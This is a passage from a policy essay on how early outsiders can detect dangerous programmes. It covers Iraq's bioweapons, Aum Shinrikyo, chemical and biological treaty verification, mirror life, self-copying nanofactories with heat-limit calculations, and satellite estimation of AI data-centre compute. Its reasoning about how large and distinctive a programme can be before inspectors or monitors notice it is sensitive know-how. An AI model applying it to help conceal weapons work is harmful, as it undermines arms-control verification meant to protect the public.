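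The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* describes another find in the export records. French and Russian experts had said that Al Hakam could not be a weapons plant without a certain type of powerful ventilator, which it lacked. Inspectors learned that Iraq had ordered one, and interviews convinced them that it was meant for Al Hakam.

Iraqi officials first said that rioters had destroyed the missing growth media and its paperwork in 1991. UN officials called this excuse "a joke" in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says*. Iraqi officials also claimed that hospitals had used the media. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* explains why that claim was not credible either. Inspectors had found 22 tonnes unused, about 20 tonnes were missing, and neither the types nor the amounts suited Iraqi hospitals.

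Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons agents. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a US Senate report, quotes an American intelligence estimate that Iraq did so only when UNSCOM confronted it with the evidence on growth media. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected, and Iraq then admitted having filled bombs and missile warheads. Records of growth media imports had forced the first admission before the defection of Kamel, who often gets the credit for exposing the programme.

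The interpretation time d in the earlier formula was nearly four years, even though the inspectors had powers they gained only because Iraq had been defeated in war. Iraq could also still use its cover story. UNSCOM later found that in July 1995, the month of the admission, Iraq had agreed to buy a large fermentation vessel from Russia, again supposedly for animal feed. No outsider established whether Russia delivered it.

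### A cult that police were already investigating

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made chemical weapons without state support. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult tested the nerve agent sarin on sheep at a remote Australian property. In June 1994 it attacked the homes of three judges in Matsumoto who were hearing a case against it. The judges survived, but eight other people died.

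Police at first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the victims. In July, people living near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes, and by November police had found chemical traces of sarin in the soil there. They were preparing to raid the cult when its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospital. Police searched the compounds only after the attack, and found large stocks of chemical and biological material.

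Police therefore had about four months of warning after the soil tests. They spent it building a case and preparing to raid a group that had legal protection as a religion, but this took longer than the time they had. This happened in a well-policed country, where the authorities needed no treaty or foreign government's consent to enter the buildings.

The cult also tried to make biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) judge in *Aum Shinrikyo* that this programme failed, although NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it the most extensive that any non-state group had attempted. The cult had money, buildings and equipment, so it probably failed for lack of skill. Ordinary-looking hardware removes one obstacle to a weapon, but a group still needs expertise, which the essay *AI and cheap weapons* predicts free expert help will supply.

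### Size and distinctiveness

A big programme isn't necessarily easier to spot than a small one, because size is separate from distinctiveness, which depends on what legal activity looks like in the same place. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge encourages the opposite assumption because it was both enormous and unlike anything else.

Biopreparat was huge, but the Soviet Union needed vaccines and antibiotics and would have had institutes and factories for them anyway. Iraq's purchases of a few tens of tonnes of growth media stood out because the country had so little legitimate use for them. The same orders from a country with a large drug industry might have attracted no attention. A weapons programme can therefore become harder to recognise as civilian biotechnology grows around it, even if its owners do nothing to hide it.

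A larger programme still runs a greater risk of exposure, because each additional employee might talk. Even so, a programme with tens of thousands of staff lasted 17 years before a senior scientist defected. Tucker adds that biological agents, unlike fissile materials, give off no telltale radiation, so investigators depend more on people and paperwork.

### Two treaties

Because chemical weapons plants can resemble ordinary industrial plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires states to declare their relevant plants and lets inspectors check them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no equivalent system.

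| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Permanent body | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff | Support unit of four people |
| Declarations | Compulsory, covering weapons and relevant industry | Annual information reports, which many states do not file |
| Routine inspections | Yes, at military and industrial sites | None |
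| If one member suspects another | Challenge inspection at any site | Consultations, or a complaint to the UN Security Council |

Any member of the CWC can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared plant at short notice. The suspected state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The procedure may deter cheating, but it is untested, since no member requested an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser would have to reveal some of what it knew, and a search that found nothing would help the suspect.

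Routine inspections can also miss what a state leaves out of its declaration. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. The CWC has worked better for declared stockpiles, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified that all of them had been destroyed.

Biological weapons would be harder to inspect than chemical ones. Inspectors can compare the weight of a chemical arsenal, like that of a plutonium stock, with the records. But microbes multiply, so inspectors who measure the amount in a freezer learn little about how much a state could have a few weeks later.

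Governments spent the 1990s trying to give the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) a verification system. Experts studied possible measures from 1991, and a negotiating group began work in 1995 on a protocol with compulsory declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the general approach. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Because the group worked by consensus, the American rejection ended the talks.

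Supporters of the protocol thought it could deter cheating and make it more expensive, even if it didn't catch every cheat. The Soviet programme offers evidence for both sides. Its network of plausible civilian institutes might well have passed occasional visits, as Al Hakam did for years. But under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union falsely described its work as purely defensive in its BWC reports, and no inspector had the right to check them.

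The current talks began after a 2022 review conference set up a working group, with verification as one of seven subjects. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC through an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged BWC members to focus more on the political opening than on the proposal's details. But when the group met in August 2026, the American delegation questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. Members are also divided over export controls, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some want easier access to biological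 materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

*The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reported that delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text by the end of August. The group is further from success than that figure suggests, because agreement on any paragraph lapses unless every member accepts the whole document. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

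The BWC will probably have no routine inspections until the 2030s, even if its members adopt the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The draft recommends another working group, which would develop verification measures and report to the review conference due in 2032. It would also raise the support unit's staff from four to seven. The chairman has suggested finding ways for the 2027 conference to put some of the current group's other decisions into effect at once.

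### A warning that came from research

Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone had created it. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. They judged that nobody could make such an organism for at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders not support the work, unless strong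 evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them, including Adamala, had previously worked towards making a mirror cell.

Scientists and policymakers discussed the question at conferences in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary moratorium. The main disagreement is about where research should stop. Nonliving mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes such molecules, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that a mirror organism was still far off and that broad restrictions could block valuable research. Others want to stop some intermediate steps too, because a ban on only the last step would leave little time to enforce it.

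If the estimate of a decade is right, this is far more warning than outsiders had of Biopreparat or Al Hakam. The warning came early because the researchers worked openly, understood the danger and had not been ordered to keep quiet. Better laboratory tools could make that time shorter. The BWC would forbid a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but it does not cover one made out of scientific curiosity, so restraint in that case depends on funders, national rules and the researchers themselves. A laboratory that ignored the recommendation would not need an unusual building, and its work would look like ordinary biochemistry from outside.

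## Nanotechnology and factories that copy themselves

Nobody has built the machines that most worry writers on nanotechnology, so the evidence comes from calculations, interviews with specialists and a few laboratory experiments. It suggests that the first such machine would take a long time to develop. But if it could copy itself, producing a dangerous number of copies might take only days or weeks.

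### What a nanofactory would be

The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This definition covers carbon nanotubes and many other materials that laboratories already make. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a much more specific proposal, and nobody can do it yet. Carbon nanotubes do not count as APM because they do not provide a programmable way to build large objects.

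*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the *nanofactory* proposed by Eric Drexler. The machine would be the size of a desktop device or larger and would use molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, huge numbers of tiny devices would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in a set order, following a data file as a 3D printer does. Drexler suggests that nanofactories could make everything modern industry makes and more, including other nanofactories.

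A nanofactory would need somebody to supply it with feedstock, power and cooling, unlike the self-copying speck in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which would live off its surroundings. Drexler considers his analysis of nanofactories more certain than his analysis of the speck.

### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler made his main technical case in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). He calculated that such machinery could position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and assemble a one-kilogram object in less than three hours.

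Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon. Smalley made two objections, which became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that a device that handles atoms has to be made of atoms, so its fingers would be too thick for the work. The second was that an atom bound to a finger firmly enough to be carried might not come off. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering repeated both objections in 2004 and dismissed fears of self-copying machines as science fiction. Drexler replied that critics were attacking a universal assembler, able to build any possible object, which he had never proposed.

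GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a version of the same review with full notes, records the opinions of two physicists whose views fall between Drexler's and Smalley's. Philip Moriarty, who uses microscopes to move single atoms, thought Smalley had misunderstood the chemistry and that mechanical force alone had been shown to drive reactions between single atoms. But he doubted that anyone could extend the method to most materials or to large objects. Richard Jones pointed out that living cells are full of molecular machines, so nanoscale machinery is clearly possible. But he thought rigid machines of Drexler's kind might not survive the jostling of molecules at ordinary temperatures. If they worked only in a cold vacuum, he wrote, their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

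The US National Academies reviewed the question in 2006 at Congress's request. Their committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which engineers later built, and with then-current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

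As of 2015, Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof that advanced nanotechnology is possible or impossible. Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, has since guessed that there is a 20–70% chance that it is possible and a 4–5% chance that it arrives by 2040. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports both figures and notes that he calls the 2040 guess unstable.

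### Whether a state could develop it unnoticed

Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists, partly about how much warning the world would get. They thought a sudden gain in dangerous capability would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret government programme. Drexler gave the fullest statement of this view in the interview notes. He said in October 2014 that development could be surprisingly fast, but that observers would see substantial advances first. For instance, they could track the stiffness of the structures researchers made or the number of moving parts in their machines.

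80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, also thinks warning signs very likely, and gives the example of companies forming to pursue the technology.

Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, was less confident. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, he described a secret state programme that would work on several component technologies at once. Its engineers would also design products that nobody could yet make, so that production could begin as soon as the tools existed. This is the reverse of a hardware overhang, in which the machines come first. Phoenix thought such a programme might take as little as ten years and give no warning.

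One objection is that outsiders would notice when leading physicists and chemists stopped publishing, as Flyorov noticed during the Manhattan Project. Phoenix answered that the government would need physicists and chemists but not famous ones, and that few people would notice if obscure scientists stopped publishing.

Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, disagreed with Phoenix. He expected people to notice gaps in chemical shipments, research budgets and scientists' time. He also thought a secret, centralised project would be inefficient, because early progress in a field depends on lucky discoveries that a fixed plan tends to exclude. He doubted, for example, that a secret nanofactory programme would have found *DNA origami*, a method of folding DNA into chosen shapes.

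The build-up in Phoenix's scenario takes ten years, longer than the Soviet or British bomb programme took, so it would leave plenty of time for warning if anybody noticed it. If observers first noticed the programme after eight years and took another year to understand it, they would still have a year's warning by the earlier formula. They would have no warning only if the programme stayed secret almost to the end.

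Biopreparat kept its secret for longer than that, with tens of thousands of staff, so we can't rule this out. But Biopreparat could draw on existing microbiology and earlier biological weapons. An APM programme would have to make basic discoveries, so Marblestone's point about inefficiency is more persuasive here than it would be for a weapon that engineers already understood.

Part of the case against Phoenix may not last. Drexler and Marblestone both called a secret project unlikely "in the present climate", and Marblestone explained that no government was known to treat the technology as a priority. Good results in open laboratories could give governments more reason to start secret programmes and leave those programmes less to discover.

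### What laboratories can do now

Researchers are following two routes towards atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The hard route uses scanning-probe microscopes to move atoms or small molecules one at a time. The soft route uses biological molecules such as DNA and proteins, which assemble themselves in water. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone all considered the soft route more promising, while Moriarty preferred the hard one.

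The clearest recent progress is on the hard route, at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface. CBN instead moves a flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on a silicon surface, so that each molecule serves as a tip and the chip is the workpiece.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these molecules to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site. They then stripped a protective iodine atom from one of the tool molecules to expose its carbon pair. With the voltage at zero, they brought the chip and the molecule together, 50 trillionths of a metre closer at each attempt, until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they drew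 the chip back, the carbon came away from the tool and stayed on the chip.

The transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in an X, and in other experiments it lengthened pairs into chains of four atoms. The hardest step, which completed a second chain beside the first, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts, or 84%. At least for this reaction, the results count against the sticky-fingers objection, because the tool usually let go when its operators wanted it to.

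A nanofactory is a very long way off. The X contained 18 carbon atoms, while a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵. If each step had a 93% chance of success and errors were not repaired, the chance of completing 100 steps would be about 0.07%. The team also worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and Jones thought the technology would hardly matter in such conditions.

A companion experiment shows how much depends on the tool's design. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same molecule on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They rarely completed more than about five planned steps in a row. They then made a similar tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of a germanium atom, so that it would hold its carbon pair more firmly.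 The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees above it, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can provide. With it they removed about ten atoms in sequence.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a summary of the company's papers, states that the work they report is not a molecular assembler. But the work may be ahead of some expectations. In 2014, Moriarty's optimistic estimate was that building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom might be possible in about 30 years. Twelve years later, CBN can extend a few structures upwards from a surface.

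CBN's history is also a small test of whether outsiders notice such work. One of the company's scientists writes on his blog, Somewhereville, that he joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008 and that the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017 (*Frontiers of Longevity Science*). For years the group published little. It filed patent applications instead of submitting journal articles, according to the blog's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, which announced the group's first experimental paper on these tools in August 2025. In *Nanofactory Roadmap*, Freitas and Merkle list a development plan dated "2008/2025". It was apparently written in 2008, and their website, the Nanofactory Collaboration, gives 2025 as the publication date.

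By the standard of 80,000 Hours, a warning sign therefore appeared in 2008 at the latest, when a company with "Nanofactory" in its name was hiring. Anyone who read patents could have followed the work, but a reader of scientific journals would have missed most of it for 17 years, even though nobody was trying to hide it from foreign intelligence agencies. A state programme that filed no patents would leave less evidence.

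On the soft route, researchers can already produce precise structures in bulk. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that DNA origami has yielded boxes, gears and rotors, and that one small batch can contain about a trillion copies of a design. A typical flat piece has around 200 points where chemists can attach something else. But these structures are soft, and nobody has yet used them to build the stiff machinery of a nanofactory. Shvydun and colleagues call scaling up a huge barrier for atomically precise manufacturing in general, because each increase in size adds places where something can go wrong.

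Newer work has mostly improved the manufacturing. The digest MNT Weekly Delta (June 2026) listed rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures, and a computer method for designing structures about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The previous day's issue mentioned arrays of shape-changing DNA robots, described in *Science Robotics* in November 2025.

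Drexler argues in AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has removed an obstacle to developing this technology. He still expects a long series of steps, starting with engineered proteins and continuing through several generations of materials and devices. These steps would give observers many chances to notice progress, but 80,000 Hours points out that automated research could considerably shorten the time they take.

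### How copying shortens the build-up

Once a nanofactory works, the rate of copying matters more than the difficulty of making the first one. Phoenix gave the example of a factory that copies itself in a day. There would be two factories after one day, four after two days, and 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, after 30 days.

Drexler thought copying could be much faster. He estimated that a molecular device inside a nanofactory might perform 100 million reactions a second. He reduced that to one million to allow for the rest of the machinery, and still calculated that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, thirty doublings would take a little over eight hours.

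His estimate assumes enough power and cooling, which is a hard condition to meet. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, used a figure of Drexler's to put the waste heat from this kind of chemistry at about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. A factory that made one kilogram in 1,000 seconds would give off 100 kilowatts of heat, about as much as fifty electric kettles.

The same figure indicates when outsiders might notice the slower, daily copying. The table assumes that each factory weighs one kilogram.

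| Day | Factories | Total mass | Average waste heat that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 tonne | 0.6 megawatts |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1,000 tonnes | 600 megawatts |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 1 million tonnes | 620,000 megawatts |

On day 10 the project gives off no more heat than a modest industrial workshop and fits in a small building. By day 20 it needs as much power as a medium-sized power station supplies, which is hard to hide. By day 30 it uses about 6% of the power humanity generated in 2000, by Freitas's figure. The build-up is therefore visible for only about ten days, and a state that wanted only a few hundred thousand factories could stop before then.

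Better detection gives little extra time. An observer who could detect a stockpile a thousand times smaller would spot the project only ten doublings earlier, which is ten days at one copy a day and less than three hours at Drexler's rate. More efficient factories would cancel that gain. Drexler thought waste heat might in theory fall to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case the project's heat output on day 30 would be what the table gives for day 20.

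Copying also violates the fifth condition in the chain, that a half-built project is a long way from doing harm. In this case the project has half its final stock one day before it finishes. Analysts who needed six months to interpret the evidence, as in the earlier example, would be months late.

The need for raw material would slow the process but might not reveal much. Delivering a million tonnes takes a lot of trucks or a pipeline, but a thousand tonnes would be an ordinary delivery to a chemical plant. Buying carbon and nitrogen would not attract attention the way Iraq's purchases of growth media did, because industry already buys both in huge amounts.

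### Freitas's heat limit

Heat matters even more in the best-known nanotechnology disaster scenario, in which self-copying machines escape and turn living things into more machines. Drexler called this the "gray goo problem". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast it could happen and whether anybody would notice in time.

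He began by ignoring heat. He estimated that the smallest workable machine of this kind would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and need perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. If copying never slowed, the total mass would grow as

mass after time t = starting mass × e^(t / copying time)

The world's living matter contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Reaching that mass would take 76 copying times, or 7,600 seconds (about two hours).

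Freitas then looked for things that would slow the machines down. Wind would take about 30 days to spread them round the world from one place, but only six hours if somebody released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Shortages of certain elements, especially sulphur, might make copying up to 41 times slower, but neither limit guarantees much warning.

Heat is a much tighter limit. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, most of it near the end because half the machines appear in the last round of copying. The Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer planet radiates more. The shortest time the last round can take is therefore

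time = heat released / (heat radiated at the new temperature − sunlight absorbed)

In Freitas's simplified model, sunlight and radiation balance at 281 kelvin (8°C). At 4°C warmer, or 285 kelvin, the planet radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which is his figure of about 20 months. He chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would detect that much warming immediately. Faster machines would heat the planet more, so people would notice them sooner.

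| Average temperature of the Earth's surface | Shortest time at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest time at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4°C above the starting point) | About 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19°C above) | About 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | About 12 days | 17 minutes |

The right-hand column uses Drexler's theoretical minimum for waste heat. Freitas knew of no design that came close to it, and thought that machines able to digest every kind of living matter would be especially inefficient. The 20-month figure therefore applies to inefficient machines, and more efficient ones might take less time.

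The heat also appears late. If the machines kept the planet at or below 300 kelvin, they could copy at full speed until they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. Starting from a single machine, they would reach that mass in less than two hours if nothing else slowed them. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months, and nearly all the warning time would fall in that period.

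Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect every version he examined early enough, but one would leave very little time: solar-powered machines that float in the air and build themselves mostly from carbon dioxide. They would dim sunlight by 1% after 1.85 days and block it completely about 3.5 hours later. Dust monitors a million times more sensitive would add less than 11 hours of warning. Freitas proposed a defensive fleet of machines carrying fine nets, which would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. The fleet could still catch up, because the floating machines would stop multiplying exponentially once they shaded one another, but only if somebody had already built it and stationed it around the world.

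McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, soon objected that machines could destroy living matter without converting all of it, so the destruction might spread perhaps ten times faster than Freitas's heat calculation allows. The machines might also move heat away from the area where they were spreading. McCluskey was more troubled by the suggestion that detection is the hardest part of the problem, because people sometimes fail to stop wildfires and invasions even when they detect them early.

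His first objection weakens the 20-month figure but not the link between speed and heat. His second objection applies to any technology whose threat can double while governments decide what to do.

### Weapons before runaway replicators

Drexler and Phoenix later argued, in a 2004 paper quoted in Freitas's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006), that weapons were a more pressing worry than runaway replicators because they would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. A runaway replicator would have to move around, protect itself, carry its own instructions, digest whatever it found and build copies, all in one tiny package. A nanofactory needs few of these abilities, and nobody would produce such a replicator by accident while trying to build a nanofactory.

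An army has little use for a replicator it can't control, but it could use a factory that doubles its output every day. Phoenix worried that a country with a large enough lead might gain a decisive military advantage from the exponential growth of its arsenal. Its rivals might foresee this and attack first. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. If so, nanofactories could remove much of the delay and warning that still come with building an enrichment plant.

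Freitas's heat limit offers less protection against someone building an arsenal, because it concerns the conversion of all living matter, and even a very large arsenal would weigh far less than that. Satellites might detect the heat from a big production site, but it would look like another hot factory, and analysts would still have to work out what it made.

### Proposals for arms control

In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. He also wanted a long research programme on defences, and infrared satellites to watch the Earth's whole surface for unexplained hot spots. Phoenix and Drexler agreed in 2004 that such machines should be illegal.

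Others have looked at weapons more broadly. Mark Gubrud presented a paper on nanotechnology and international security in 1997, and Jürgen Altmann published an article on the military uses of nanotechnology in 2004. Sean Howard argued for an "inner space treaty" in *Disarmament Diplomacy* in 2002. Freitas cites Howard among the critics who would block all research on molecular manufacturing.

Freitas opposed a complete ban because he expected it to fail and to hinder responsible groups working on defences more than anyone else. He preferred to regulate each use according to its danger, as governments do with explosives, from light rules for fireworks to international treaties for nuclear bombs. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted to give up the technology, replied that a worldwide nanotechnology defence itself looked "outlandishly dangerous".

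Copying would make either kind of agreement hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate small errors in their accounts, since a state needs kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. But a single undeclared nanofactory could replace a whole forbidden stockpile in a month. Inspectors face the same problem with microbes in a freezer, because a small sample can be grown into a large supply.

One way round this is to control what the machines can do instead of how many there are. Drexler suggested nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. Freitas mentions a "broadcast architecture", in which machines depend on instructions sent from outside and so can't copy themselves independently. Inspectors would then have to examine designs and software, and would need some assurance that the owner could not remove the restriction after the inspection.

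Freitas's moratorium also exempts computer simulations, which he considered essential preparation. A state could therefore comply fully while designing ahead, as Phoenix described, and then need only a working machine to begin production. Inspections would be most useful before that machine exists, while progress still requires years of laboratory work. But much of that work would use microscopes that universities already own, and governments have little reason to negotiate over a technology that may never work.

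## How much hardware frontier AI needs and how small a site can be found

Powerful AI, unlike the nanofactory, already exists. As Shulman and Armstrong wrote, it needs only skilled researchers and computers. But the computers for *frontier AI*, the most capable current systems, now fill sites that use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can easily find such sites, but they can hardly tell a site a ten-thousandth as large from an ordinary building. How much warning outsiders get from the hardware therefore depends on how much of it a dangerous project would need.

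### The largest AI data centres

The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI publishes estimates for 99 AI data centres, which are buildings or groups of buildings full of specialised AI chips. The largest at the end of November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated its *IT power*, the electrical capacity that the computing equipment needs, at 1,246 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 50%. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the city of San Diego's average draw as about 800 MW. That ranking, from early November, listed Colossus 2 second, at an estimated 946 MW, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW.

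A more direct measure for AI is *compute*, the computing power available to train or run a model. Epoch AI counts it in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) calculations a second. Colossus 2 had about 1.475 million H100-equivalents at the end of November.

The stages in the table come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page dated August 2026, before the latest expansion.

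| Date | Stage | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Builders start clearing land beside an existing building | 0 | 0 | – |
| October 2025 | First group of chips running | 239 | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Second group running | 490 | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Further expansion running | 946 | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
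| Early 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,531 | 1,824,000 | $58.0 billion |

By June 2026 the site had cost tens of billions of dollars, as did the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. Most of the money pays for equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a standard estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities.

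Large AI data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Early nuclear weapons projects took longer, at seven years on average.

Data centres also come into use in stages, so the fifth condition in the chain, that a half-built project is still far from doing harm, holds less well for them than for a bomb. Less than eight months after land clearing began, Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents running, close to the total of about 300,000 that the largest site in the world had four months earlier. An observer who noticed the clearing on the first day and needed six months to interpret it would have had less than two months' warning of the first stage. In practice nobody needed six months, because the owner talked about the project in public.

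The record for computing capacity at a single site was about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Epoch AI found that it has doubled every seven months since then. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates imply that compute per megawatt at record sites has grown by roughly 40% a year. A site of a given physical size therefore provides more compute with each generation of chips.

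Leading developers use only part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A single training run may soon need a large share of that amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, projected that the largest run two years later would use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend continued.

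These figures describe what leading companies choose to use. Nobody knows the minimum hardware a dangerous system would need, and the amount needed for a given capability falls as methods improve.

### Measuring a site from outside

AI chips give off an unusual amount of heat for the space they occupy. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. The cooling equipment usually has to go outside, around the building or on its roof. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team focuses on cooling because it indicates power, which in turn indicates compute and cost.

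The team first has to find the site, usually by checking news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases and then searching satellite images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the team looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, the team also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

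Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Some of the satellite images needed are free, and commercial ones cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

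To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and the fans on each, and measures the fans. It worked out from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

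The researchers then estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other equipment. They usually have to infer the type of chip from what its owner was buying at the time.

Images of Colossus 2 from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. A later company filing made it possible to check that estimate. It described a first group of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using about 210 MW. Epoch AI took that figure to cover only the servers and added 14% for other computing equipment, which gives the 239 MW in the table. Each of these processors counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the group comes to about 278,000 H100-equivalents.

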